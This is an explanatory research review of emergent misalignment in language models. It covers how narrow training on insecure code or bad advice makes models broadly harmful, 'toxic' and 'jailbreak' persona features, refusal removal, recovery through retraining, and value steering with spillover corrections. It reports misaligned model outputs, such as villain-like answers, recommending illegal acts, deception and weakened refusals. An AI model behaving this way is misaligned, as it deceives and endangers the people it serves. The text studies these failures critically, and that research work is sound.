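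The check is rough because it uses only 23 questions for hallucination and 71 for sycophancy, all on subjects missing from the training data. Qwen3.8-27B could have learned to hallucinate only about the subjects it trained on, which would make it a rare example of narrow learning, or it could have learned nothing. The results don't distinguish between these possibilities because the team never asked the fine-tuned models about their training subjects. Asking those questions would be easy, and training the state-space mechanism as well would then test the architectural explanation.

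### Judges, single runs and lost ability

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that research of this kind needs more robust experiments. They show that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can change a misalignment rate substantially, and that such a rate doesn't distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. EMERGE handles some of these problems better than others.

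The choice of cutoffs has little effect on how the models rank. Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of cutoffs for coherence and misalignment, and the only models that changed places were those in the middle of the table, where scores are close. But they report this stability for the average Δ, while the evidence that misbehaviour spreads unevenly comes from the individual behaviours.

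The judges are a weaker point. One person labelled 425 answers by hand, and the team compared part of this set with the judges' labels. Averaged over the behaviours, agreement was about 0.6 for each judge (Cohen's kappa). It was lowest for weapons risk, at 0.30 for both judges, and for deception, at 0.44 and 0.36. These are also the two behaviours that seem to spread most and least. Each of their agreement figures rests on only about 22 answers, and the labelled set was chosen to include many difficult cases, so the judges are probably better on ordinary answers. The judges agreed with each other at 0.80, but they may share some mistakes.

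Each of the 104 models comes from a single training run. The paper's margins of error, often less than 0.01 either way for the average Δ, account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between training runs. This matters most for the 68% of pairs that differed despite identical scores. By testing the same fine-tuned model on different samples of questions, Domingues and colleagues estimated that measurement noise alone produces a largest difference of about 0.07 between two profiles. The median among all pairs with identical scores was 0.28. Two training runs on the same data could differ by more than 0.07, and if they often differed by 0.20 on deception, much of the 68% would be noise. Repeating a few of the 104 runs would show how serious this problem is.

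Loss of ability explains little of the pattern. Changes in ability correlated only weakly with changes in hallucination (−0.27) and deception (−0.16), which could both appear to rise when a model has forgotten a fact. Deception also rose by 0.40 on the half of its items that state the relevant fact in the prompt, where the model doesn't need to remember it. The results for Ministral-3-14B call for more caution because it lost 6.7 points of ability and its share of coherent answers fell by 23 points, so its scores cover a smaller and possibly unusual selection of answers.

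### Which questions go wrong

Misalignment also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights on insecure code and had an LLM judge score how harmless its answers were, from 0 to 100. Before fine-tuning, the model scored at least 97 on each of the 24 original questions. Afterwards, it scored 78 when asked for its wish and 98 when asked for three philosophical thoughts. It scored 83 on the plain version of "I feel bored" and almost 100 on a version that used JSON, a data format.

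They then tried to predict such differences from the model's state before the harmful training. They ran each test question through the untrained model (untrained on the harmful data, that is) and recorded its activations a. They chose 150 random directions d in activation space and measured how strongly each question pointed along each one:

x = (a · d)²

The team fitted a regression to predict each question's later harmlessness score from its 150 values of x. On new questions, it explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the training data, the test questions and how the team summarised the activations. In the best case, the typical error fell from 24 points to 16. So part of what determines which questions get harmful answers is present before the harmful training begins. Activations from the model's base version predicted the scores about as well.

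It's less clear what information the regression uses. It did much better than always guessing the average, and shuffling the scores removed this advantage. But activations contain a lot of information about a question's subject, and questions about crime or medicine leave more room for a harmful answer than questions about recipes. A predictor given only each question's subject might do almost as well. Comparing the two would show whether the activations also carry information about the model's particular weaknesses.

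Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea that harmful training mainly undoes a model's safety training and brings back the base model's behaviour. If so, the base and misaligned models should do badly on the same questions, but their scores correlated at only about 0.3. The base version of the coding model did worse than the misaligned version on a question about gender roles (78 against 99) but better on the question about the model's wish. Undoing the safety training may contribute, but it doesn't explain the pattern by itself.

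### Overlap between training and test questions

Zhang and colleagues suggest that some test questions shift more than others because the model represents them more like the training questions. They found the 128 directions along which the training questions' activations varied most, and measured how much of each test question's activation lay along those directions. They also measured how well the shifts in the training questions' activations could reproduce the shift in the test question's activation.

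At the last token of the prompt, halfway through the network, overlap before training explained 84% of the variation in how similarly the questions shifted. Replacing the 128 directions with random ones reduced this to 3%. Overlap explained only 26% of the variation in the last layer, and between 18% and 25% when the team averaged over all the tokens in a prompt.

Even the 84% figure measures activations rather than harmful answers. The model's activations on a question can shift in the same direction as on the training questions while its answer stays harmless, and Zhang and colleagues did not show that more overlap between these shifts leads to worse answers. Their evidence on activations comes from three combinations of model, training data and test questions, all with Qwen models of the same size. The result supports an account of how changes spread, but developers cannot yet use overlap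 to predict which questions will get harmful answers.

In the same study, the better a model fitted the harmful training data, the more misaligned it usually became elsewhere, which suggests that the two are hard to separate. The team trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but became less misaligned. On 320 test questions, a run that fitted the training data better than another never scored more than about two points higher on harmlessness. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly found that changing the training settings reduced spillover mostly by weakening the trained behaviour too.

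Two further datasets used chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than training on the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. This fits poorly with EMERGE, where the controls showed almost no misalignment.

### Removing refusals on one subject

Overlapping representations also appear in a study of refusals by Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*. They trained two small open models to refuse less on one subject, then measured refusals on six others. This training did not require harmful answers. When the subject was public safety, both models also refused less on most other subjects, including bias. When it was cybersecurity, the effect was narrower, mainly a drop in safety refusals in one of the models. Adding examples of refusals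 on the other subjects restored most of the lost refusals.

Misbehaviour spread most to subjects that the original model represented in its early layers as similar to the subject of the intervention. In the 2025 preprint *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, the representation of cybersecurity most resembled that of safety, while safety resembled all the other subjects. This matches the narrow effect of the cybersecurity intervention and the broad effect of the safety intervention. Similarity matched the spread less well in the work of Ong and colleagues, where the similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the spillover. But the preprint's result rests on two interventions, and it shows the comparison for only one layer of one model. Safety is also a broad category that shares content with most of the others, so some of the spread may reflect how the researchers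 sorted their test questions.

Refusing less also differs from emergent misalignment in the original sense, because a model can comply with harmful requests and still answer innocent questions normally, as the jailbroken models mostly did in the insecure-code experiment. To find out whether the models that refuse less have also become malicious, researchers would have to ask them the open-ended questions about wishes and boredom.

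## Adding and removing a persona direction

A popular explanation for emergent misalignment is that narrow harmful training strengthens a persona the model already had. The text a model first learns from includes many villains, cynics and con artists, and a character who gives bad advice about cars would probably also recommend robbing a bank. If this explanation is right, researchers should be able to find such a persona in an ordinary model's activations. Adding it should cause broad misbehaviour, and removing it from a harmful model should reduce misbehaviour.

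### Comparing a model before and after training

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this at OpenAI with a sparse autoencoder. The activations at one layer form a list of thousands of numbers, and single numbers in it rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the list from a large dictionary of directions:

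h ≈ b + Σ fₖ(h) dₖ

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, dₖ is the direction of feature k, and fₖ(h) is how active that feature is. For any one token, fₖ(h) is zero for nearly every feature. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is most active.

Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong answers about one subject, such as health or car maintenance. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning.

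A rise alone doesn't prove that a feature affects the answers, so the team steered with the top 1,000 features. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and subtracted it from those of the misaligned models. They then picked the ten features that most strongly increased misalignment when added and reduced it when subtracted, with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

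The strongest feature, which the team named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by giving it a new character. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. How much its activity rose distinguished all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the ordinary test still found no misalignment.

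The method can only find features in the autoencoder's dictionary, which comes from text GPT-4o had seen before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had created a new direction, the autoencoder would have represented it as a mixture of old ones. Adding the persona's direction to the original model was enough to cause misalignment, which is better evidence that the persona already existed.

The toxic persona was only one of the ten features in this study, and several of the others are related to sarcasm. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a satire feature could cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and their "sarcasm in fiction" feature was more active. No single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour found in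 any of the fine-tuned models.

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits, and they don't require a dictionary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a plain-language description of the trait is enough to produce one. Developers can also use these vectors to monitor a model, or add them during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't have to move in that direction itself to fit the data.

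### A core shared by four subjects

A direction found by comparing a model with its misaligned copy may have been created by the training rather than used by it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) therefore extracted the persona direction from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any misalignment training. The model processed each response twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the same speaker as cautious. The words of the response were identical, so the difference in activations reflects how the prompt described the speaker.

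Nadaf repeated this for code, medicine, finance and sports, and summarised each subject's differences with four directions, which span a subspace. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times as much as random ones. The ratio is so large because random subspaces hardly overlap at all in a space with 5,120 dimensions. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. The prompts also described the same kind of speaker in every subject, which would produce some overlap. But about 82% of the shared persona core lies outside the shared style core, so the persona includes more than writing style.

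Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations while fine-tuning the model on harmful data. If the columns of U are the directions of the subspace, this replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − UUᵀh

and leaves everything outside the subspace alone. The table compares this with three other interventions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% with ordinary training, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
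| Remove it from the weight gradients during training | 26.6% | 26.7% with ordinary training |
| Add it to the untouched model | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Remove it from activations after training | 36% fewer | Almost no change with a random subspace removed |

Misalignment rose steadily with the strength of the added subspace. At least 98% of the answers stayed coherent, so general damage to the model wasn't the cause.

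The 0.0% is harder to interpret, because removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the behaviour it was trained on. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000, so there was no target effect left to spill over. Nadaf acknowledges that the subspace may carry the ability to play any bad character rather than misalignment specifically. The random control is also weak, because a random subspace holds very little of the model's activity. Deleting it should do little, whereas deleting any heavily used subspace might have large effects. The intervention did not make the model incoherent, however, as its average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3.

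### Why blocking the weights did nothing

The second row of the table bears on how the persona becomes stronger. A gradient is the set of weight changes that would reduce the training error fastest. Nadaf removed the part of the gradient that would have changed how much the model's layers write into the persona subspace. For a weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream and a persona direction u, the amount written along u is

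uᵀWx

where x is the input to the matrix. Blocking the gradient keeps uᵀW fixed, but x can still change, as the input to the frozen political neurons could, because training also alters earlier layers. If x comes to resemble what the model computes when it reads a reckless speaker, the old weights will write more of the persona by themselves.

That is what one would expect if the model already had the machinery for the persona and training mainly changed when it became active.

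Nadaf contrasts two accounts of emergent misalignment. In the first, the model treats bad answers as evidence about who is writing, and its picture of the author affects its answers on every subject. In the second, training happens to change weights that unrelated behaviours also depend on. The failed block counts against the second account, but only for this subspace. The weight changes in the misaligned models were concentrated in other directions, and preventing training from using those directions did reduce a related measure of misalignment. The two experiments in the table also trained different parts of the network. The experiment that removed the subspace from activations trained seven types of matrix, while the gradient experiment trained only two.

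Another of Nadaf's results fits the first account poorly. If the model infers a malicious author from insecure code, then training on the code should cause less misalignment when users ask for it for teaching purposes, as it did with GPT-4o. The first training step pointed slightly less toward misalignment for the educational version. But after training, the educational models gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the others. These rates are low and the difference may be noise, but it is the opposite of what the first account predicts.

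### Directions that differ between datasets

If all harmful datasets strengthened the same persona, a direction taken from one misaligned model should also work in another. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared directions from four versions of Qwen2.5-32B, trained on insecure code, bad medical advice, bad financial advice and bad sports advice. After correcting for the tendency of all activations to vary along the same few directions, it found a similarity of 0.27 between the code and medical directions, and 0.12 or below for the other five pairs. Directions from repeated training runs on the same code data had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84.

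The effect of removing a direction also depends on which model it came from. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, but removing the code model's direction from the medical model did not reduce them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on the open model Olmo. Olmo's medical version gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code version's direction raised it to 15.3%.

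Part of the reason may be the format of the data. Li and colleagues found that directions from medical and financial advice were very similar in Olmo (0.77), while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as code, with the same content, reduced the similarity between the two versions' directions to 0.46. This helps reconcile these studies with Nadaf's, which found that three misaligned models had moved in nearly the same direction (0.90), because all three had learned from advice.

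Many directions can cause broad misalignment, even within one kind of data. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* (Dunefsky, 2025) fitted four vectors, each to a different piece of harmful code. Each vector made answers to unrelated questions more harmful when combined with another vector that suppressed refusals. The four vectors were much more similar than expected by chance but far from identical, with pairwise similarities of 0.22 to 0.37.

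Pushing a model away from a persona during training can also backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-weight model and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller one. Random vectors caused no increase. A likely explanation is that training compensates for the push by moving the weights toward the persona, and this change remains when the push stops. This would also explain why using persona vectors to prevent an unwanted trait involves adding the trait during training instead of subtracting it.

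Whether training strengthens the persona depends on how developers train the model. When the 32-billion-weight model was trained on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned after low-rank adaptation, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Training on bad medical advice caused misalignment with both methods. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that full fine-tuning gives the model enough freedom to learn insecure coding without the persona. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that only two of 12 open models showed consistent emergent misalignment, and that stopping the training earlier could avoid most of it.

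### Stories about villains

If the persona comes from pretraining, researchers should be able to find the kind of text it came from. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) first repeated the OpenAI experiment with four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They selected 126 features that had become more active after harmful training and whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. About a fifth of them caused misalignment when added to an aligned model.

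The strongest feature, labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. In the Qwen model, the strongest feature reached only 16%, less than fine-tuning did. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B had different effects on answers to the same question. One produced fantasies of being worshipped, another produced strict rules about gender, and the third produced calls for mass mobilisation.

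The team then searched a million web pages for the ones that activated these features most. The companies behind the models haven't published their training data, so the pages came from a similar open collection. Many of the top pages were about fictional villains, domination or abuse. Others had no common subject but shared a mocking or cynical tone.

Training on these pages did not reliably make the models misaligned. Each page, lightly cleaned, served as the answer to a matching question written by a language model. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, the rate reached 10.8%, with only 5% incoherent answers. Pairs based on one model's feature also led the other model to give misaligned answers.

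Both versions were in question-and-answer format, so the format alone can't explain the difference. The human-written pages may not read like an assistant's replies. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, which requires text that sounds like the assistant. A page about a villain may activate the persona without teaching the model that the assistant is the villain.

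A control with random web pages complicates this. After training on pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from random pages, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for pairs based on the villain pages at the same training settings. The figures for Gemma 2 were 3.8% and 6.3%. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content of the pages contributed more than the way the pairs were written, but random pages produced more than half the effect in Gemma 2. To test whether the text must be machine-written, people could write new answers about the same villains in an assistant's style.

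### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models to play 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide. Each character rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times over. Two measures summarise the ratings:

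S = average over questions of the standard deviation between characters' mean ratings

R = 1 / (average standard deviation of one character's repeated ratings of one question)

S is moral susceptibility, or how much the ratings depend on the character. R is moral robustness, or how consistently a character repeats its answers.

After training on insecure code, S rose by 70% on average and R fell by 75%. Answers also moved to the ends of the scale. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were either 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%. Costa and Vicente found no detectable loss of general knowledge.

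Training on secure code, the control, also reduced R by 60%, so most of the inconsistency comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind. Secure training also made the models choose the ends of the scale more often, but to a lesser extent (48% for GPT-4o).

The rise in S doesn't obviously fit the word "collapse". Suppose two characters give a statement average ratings of 2 and 4 before training, and 0 and 5 afterwards. The standard deviation between them rises from 1 to 2.5, so by this measure the characters have become easier to tell apart, although they have lost nuance.

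For more direct evidence, the team gave one of the Qwen models 1,000 characters and measured the effective number of directions along which its activations varied across them. At the last layer, this number fell by 10.5% after insecure training, about seven percentage points more than after secure training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only half a percentage point. Each dataset had only one training run, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

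The moral ratings are better evidence against a simple switch to an evil character. When the original models played a toxic character, they rated care and fairness low. Most of the models trained on insecure code, without being asked to play a character, rated care, fairness and nearly everything else high. They often answered open questions as a villain would, but their questionnaire answers did not fit that character.

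### Recovery and the length of answers

If harmful training mainly activates an existing persona, a little ordinary training might deactivate it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o copy that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on correct code. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original rates.

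In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested recovery by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover within about 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it, as if the safe training had made it immune.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. Rao and colleagues attribute most of the apparent rapid recovery to length. Their evidence that length explains the resistance to the second round is stronger than their evidence that it explains the rapid recovery, because the models still recovered with matched lengths. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, which may be why the safe training had such a lasting effect.

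The result means that the number of examples is a poor measure of how easily a persona can be switched off, unless the answers have similar lengths. It doesn't show that GPT-4o's recovery was an artefact, since OpenAI used different data and a different model. *Conditional misalignment* found that misbehaviour can return when a prompt resembles the original harmful data, so a low rate of misaligned answers doesn't prove that the persona has gone.

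### Breadth and unevenness

A single direction can easily explain why misbehaviour spreads widely. Whether it can also explain uneven spread depends on what varies. Suppose that dataset i moves a model a distance cᵢ along the persona direction, and that behaviour j has a sensitivity sⱼ to this movement. The change in each behaviour would then be

Δᵢⱼ = cᵢsⱼ

This allows for a lot of unevenness. Help with weapons could have a sensitivity near zero, and a behaviour with a negative sensitivity would produce an inversion. But every row of the transfer matrix would have the same proportions. If insecure code increased discrimination twice as much as it increased deception, bad legal advice would have to do the same.

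The effects of moving a model along a direction may not be proportional to the distance moved. Dunefsky found that one vector caused general misalignment at low strength and talk of hacking at high strength. Even so, if a single direction explained the misbehaviour, two datasets that moved the same model equally far along it should produce the same mix. Wang and colleagues found different mixes after training on code and on advice, which makes a single-direction explanation unlikely. EMERGE models with equal overall scores but different behaviour also count against it, although more than half of those pairs must involve two different starting models.

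Unevenness between questions is easier to reconcile with a single direction, because training may activate the persona more on some questions than on others. Nadaf's fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 58 of 83 groups of questions, and the share of misaligned answers ranged from zero to nearly half. Li and colleagues could partly predict such differences from how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answers became after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation is probably stronger than it would be for single prompts, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and chose the best layer for each model.

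Li and colleagues regard this as evidence against a general evil persona. When they told four original models to be evil, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the correlation was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, where fine-tuning gave almost the same figure (−0.65). In Olmo, at least, an evil persona and harmful training affected similar questions.

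Explaining why models differ in their mix of misbehaviour seems to require several directions, such as the toxic and sarcastic features in GPT-4o. But with enough directions, this explanation could fit any result. A fair test would be to predict a new model's mix of misbehaviour from its active features before measuring its behaviour.

Persona-model collapse predicts a different kind of unevenness, in which the model can no longer keep a character stable and its answers jump between extremes when researchers repeat the same question. If training has instead strengthened one or more personas, the model should give misaligned answers to the same questions each time. Most studies of emergent misalignment already sample each question many times, so researchers could check this by reporting the spread of the answers along with the average.

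## Steering one of Schwartz's basic human values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values predicts how a change in one value should affect all the others. This makes it easier to prove wrong than explanations based on personas, which can fit almost any mix of side effects after the fact. Researchers have begun to compare the theory's predictions with what happens when they steer a model toward values such as achievement or tradition.

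### The circle of values

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. The original 1992 theory has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for people close to oneself, while universalism extends that concern to all people and to nature. The 2012 version divides the same range into 19 narrower values, splitting self-direction, for example, into freedom of thought and freedom of action.

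The values form a circle because one decision can serve some and work against others. Defying authority expresses self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. Compatible values therefore sit next to each other, and conflicting values sit on opposite sides. Openness to change is opposite conservation, which includes security, conformity and tradition. Self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power, is opposite benevolence and universalism. When Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 6,059 people in ten countries, the values mostly appeared in the predicted order.

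Those results are correlations, whereas steering is an intervention. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues report a closer human parallel in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*. When they experimentally made one group of values more important to participants, compatible values also became more important, opposing values became less important, and values in between stayed the same. In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) found 25 experiments that tried to change people's values, only four of which considered change across the whole value system.

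Abootorabi and colleagues turned the circle into numbers. They used a list of 20 values, which adds objectivity to the 19, and spaced them evenly, 18 degrees apart. The predicted relation between two values is

cos(18° × k)

where k is the number of steps between them. It is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. Steering toward achievement should therefore make a model favour power more and favour being a dependable friend less, while its concern for a stable society stays the same. With 20 values there are 380 such predictions: 160 increases, 180 decreases and 40 cases of no change. An inversion is then any change with the wrong sign.

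### How overlapping vectors cause spillover

Steering toward value i adds a multiple α of its vector vᵢ to the model's activation h. The dot product with another value's vector vⱼ measures how far the activation points in that value's direction. To compute it, one multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. After steering, it is

(h + αvᵢ) · vⱼ = h · vⱼ + α(vᵢ · vⱼ)

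so it has changed by α times the dot product of the two vectors. For vectors of length 1, this dot product is the cosine of the angle between them.

This invented example uses vectors with two numbers instead of thousands. The activation starts at (2, 1), and the achievement vector is (1, 0). The developer adds twice the achievement vector, which moves the activation to (4, 1).

| Value | Vector | Dot product before | Dot product after | Change |
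|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| Power | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | 3.8 | +1.6 |
| Benevolence | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.0 | −3.2 | −1.2 |

Steering a model toward achievement also increases power, because their vectors point in nearly the same direction, and decreases benevolence, because its vector points away from achievement's. If a model's value vectors were arranged like Schwartz's circle and its behaviour followed this vector arithmetic, steering one value would change the others as his theory predicts.

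Behaviour may not change as the dot products predict, though. The layers after the steered one are nonlinear, so the same steering can have a large effect on one question and none on another. A model that already chooses the benevolent answer 99% of the time can't choose it much more often, however far the activation moves. A vector can also indicate a value without controlling it. Pan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect which concerns a question raises, and the directions these classifiers used were almost unrelated to those found by comparing prompted answers (cosines of 0.01 to 0.09). Finally, the dot product of two vectors is the same in either order, whereas Ong and colleagues found many pairs of behaviours that affected each other in opposite ways.

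### Averaged and optimised vectors

To test whether steering vectors form the circle, Abootorabi and colleagues built a dataset of 26,428 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that doesn't. Most come from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled by value. A language model wrote the neutral answers. For each value, the team sampled 200 pairs of answers and found a steering vector with each of seven methods. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, then compared the 190 cosines between the vectors with the 190 predicted by the circle.

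Four of the methods start from the difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of answer. The other three search for a vector that makes the model give the desired answer. The table shows each method's rank correlation with the circle and how many percentage points more often the steered model chose the answer expressing the target value. Both are base models without chat training.

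| Method | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Correlation, Llama 3.1 8B | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From activation differences* | | | | |
| Sparse autoencoder features (SAS) | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Plain average (CAA) | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| Average applied as a rotation (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| Path guided by a classifier (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
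| *Optimised for output* | | | | |
| Preference pairs (BiPO) | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| Answer probability (OPT) | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| Simulated training step (COLD-Steer) | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
| *No steering (raw activations)* | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |

The optimised vectors have almost no relation to Schwartz's circle, probably because the search can return any direction that produces the right answer, even one the model doesn't use to represent the value. An average is more constrained, since it can only contain what differs between the two sets of answers.

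Abootorabi and colleagues stress that the two kinds of vector steer their target values about equally well. That is roughly true in Qwen, but in Llama three of the four methods based on activation differences had more than twice the target effect of any optimised method. The optimised vectors in Llama may therefore lack the circular pattern partly because their effects are weak in general, which makes Qwen the better comparison.

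The match with the circle is unlikely to come from wording, since it barely changed when the team used new examples or when a language model paraphrased every question and answer. Overlap between the examples is a more serious concern. An argument about caring for a sick neighbour may also express concern for equality, and if the examples for two values overlap in this way, their vectors will be similar however the model represents the values. The team repeated the test with about half the examples drawn from arguments that had only one label. In Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for the sparse autoencoder method and from 0.46 to 0.32 for the plain average. They note that the correlation for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, and attribute this to the different mix of examples. But overlapping examples would inflate that baseline too, so its fall doesn't rule out overlap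 as the cause.

The paper also gives a probability below one in ten trillion that the strongest match arose by chance. This figure was calculated as if the 190 cosines were independent, although they come from only 20 vectors. A fairer test would shuffle the positions of the values on the circle many times and count how often the match is at least as strong as the original.

### Larger models and chat training

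With the plain-average method, larger models in the same family matched the circle better. The correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models tested (0.8 and 9 billion weights), and from 0.13 to 0.41 between Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion weights. Size is a poor guide when comparing models from different families, since Gemma 4 31B scored 0.38 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.41.

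Abootorabi and colleagues also conclude that newer model families match better at similar sizes, but this depends on which of their figures for Llama 3.1 8B is right. For the plain average, they report a correlation of 0.37 where they compare models and 0.50 where they compare methods. With the higher figure, Llama would be ahead of the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

Chat training weakened the match in Qwen3.5-9B, the only model for which the team compared base and chat versions. The correlation fell from 0.51 in the base version to 0.33 in the chat version for the sparse autoencoder method, and from 0.46 to 0.24 for the plain average. The team measured spillover only in base versions, so they can't say whether steering a chat model, as most developers do, has less human-like side effects.

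### The 380 side effects

The team measured spillover with a 20-by-20 transfer matrix built from the steered model's choices between the two kinds of answer. They subtracted row and column averages, multiplied each of the 380 adjusted side effects by its predicted cosine, and took the mean. This mean is positive if values near the target tend to rise and distant ones tend to fall. In both models, it was clearly above zero for vectors from activation differences and close to zero for the optimised vectors.

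A second measure is how steadily the average change declines as distance on the circle grows, with the 380 changes grouped by distance. A score of 1 means a perfectly steady decline. In Qwen, methods based on activation differences scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the optimised methods scored between 0.08 and 0.20. In Llama, the methods based on activation differences scored between 0.43 and 0.99, but the optimised methods scored below zero. Steering Llama toward a value with the optimised methods tended to help distant values more than close ones, so the inversions were systematic.

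Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that good vectors raise compatible values and suppress opposing ones. But a negative number in the adjusted matrix may only mean that a value rose less than average, so we would need the raw changes to tell whether opposing values fell.

Single entries in the matrix are also too noisy to interpret. The team kept 10% of the 200 pairs for testing, or 20 questions per value, so one changed answer moves an entry by five percentage points. Averages over 40 entries are much more reliable, but they can't be used to identify which pairs of values violate the theory.

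A vector's match with the circle predicted human-like spillover slightly better than its effect on the target value did (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.78 on the first measure). With only 14 combinations of method and model, that difference means little. Stronger steering also produces larger side effects, which raise the first measure whenever those effects have the right signs.

### Correcting for overlap

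Abootorabi and colleagues count it as a success when steering toward achievement also increases power, because the two values tend to go together in people. A developer who wants to change only achievement would call it a fault. Pan and colleagues also treat such spillover as a fault, and they use the dot products to try to remove it.

They collect the dot products between all the steering directions in a table called the Gram matrix, G. Suppose a developer requests changes w, such as 1 for achievement and 0 for power. Ordinary steering multiplies each direction by its entry in w and adds them up, which changes the dot products by Gw instead of w. The correction uses the multipliers

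α = G⁻¹w

so that the dot products change by GG⁻¹w, which is exactly w.

In the invented example, the dot product between achievement and power is 0.8. To raise achievement by 1 and leave power alone, the developer adds 2.78 times the achievement vector and subtracts 2.22 times the power vector. The sum is about (1, −1.33), which has a dot product of 1 with achievement and 0 with power. Removing one side effect this way can reverse another on a value the developer left out of G. Here that value is benevolence, which plain steering would have lowered by 0.6 and the corrected vector raises by 0.47.

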